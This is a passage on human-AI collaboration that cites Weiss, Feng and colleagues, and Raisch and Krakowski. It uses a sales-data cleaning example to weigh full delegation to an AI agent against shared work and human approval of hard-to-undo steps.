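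Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends delegating tasks that are well understood and self-contained, and working more closely with the AI when the necessary knowledge is still in the person's head or the task needs several perspectives. He also advises reviewing at least a sample of the delegated work. This advice doesn't depend on the paper's opening claim that people and AI do better together than alone, which the pooled experiments contradict as a general rule. It does assume that the user knows the field well enough to judge the output.

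By these standards, full autonomy is the better choice for cleaning a table under settled rules, if a program can test the totals and the analyst can restore the old file. It also suits experiments in a closed environment, which Feng and colleagues say might justify full autonomy. For example, an agent could try a thousand forecasting methods overnight on a copy of the sales data without needing approval for each one.

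Shared work is better than full autonomy when the goal becomes clear only as people see results, when important facts are not in the files, or when a mistake is hard to undo. The first two conditions apply to deciding which unusual orders to leave out, because the analyst may not know what the presentation is about until she sees the table, and the reason for the large order from Norway may have come up only in a phone call. A mistake in a report sent to customers is hard to undo, so she should approve sending it even if the agent did everything before that step.

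A task can also move between shared work and full autonomy. Weiss describes Raisch and Krakowski's argument that people first have to work closely with an AI to learn how to automate a task, and have to do so again when conditions change and the automated version fails. If the company starts recording refunds in a separate column, the analyst should share the cleaning with the agent again for a month or two, even if the agent has cleaned the table alone all year without a mistake.
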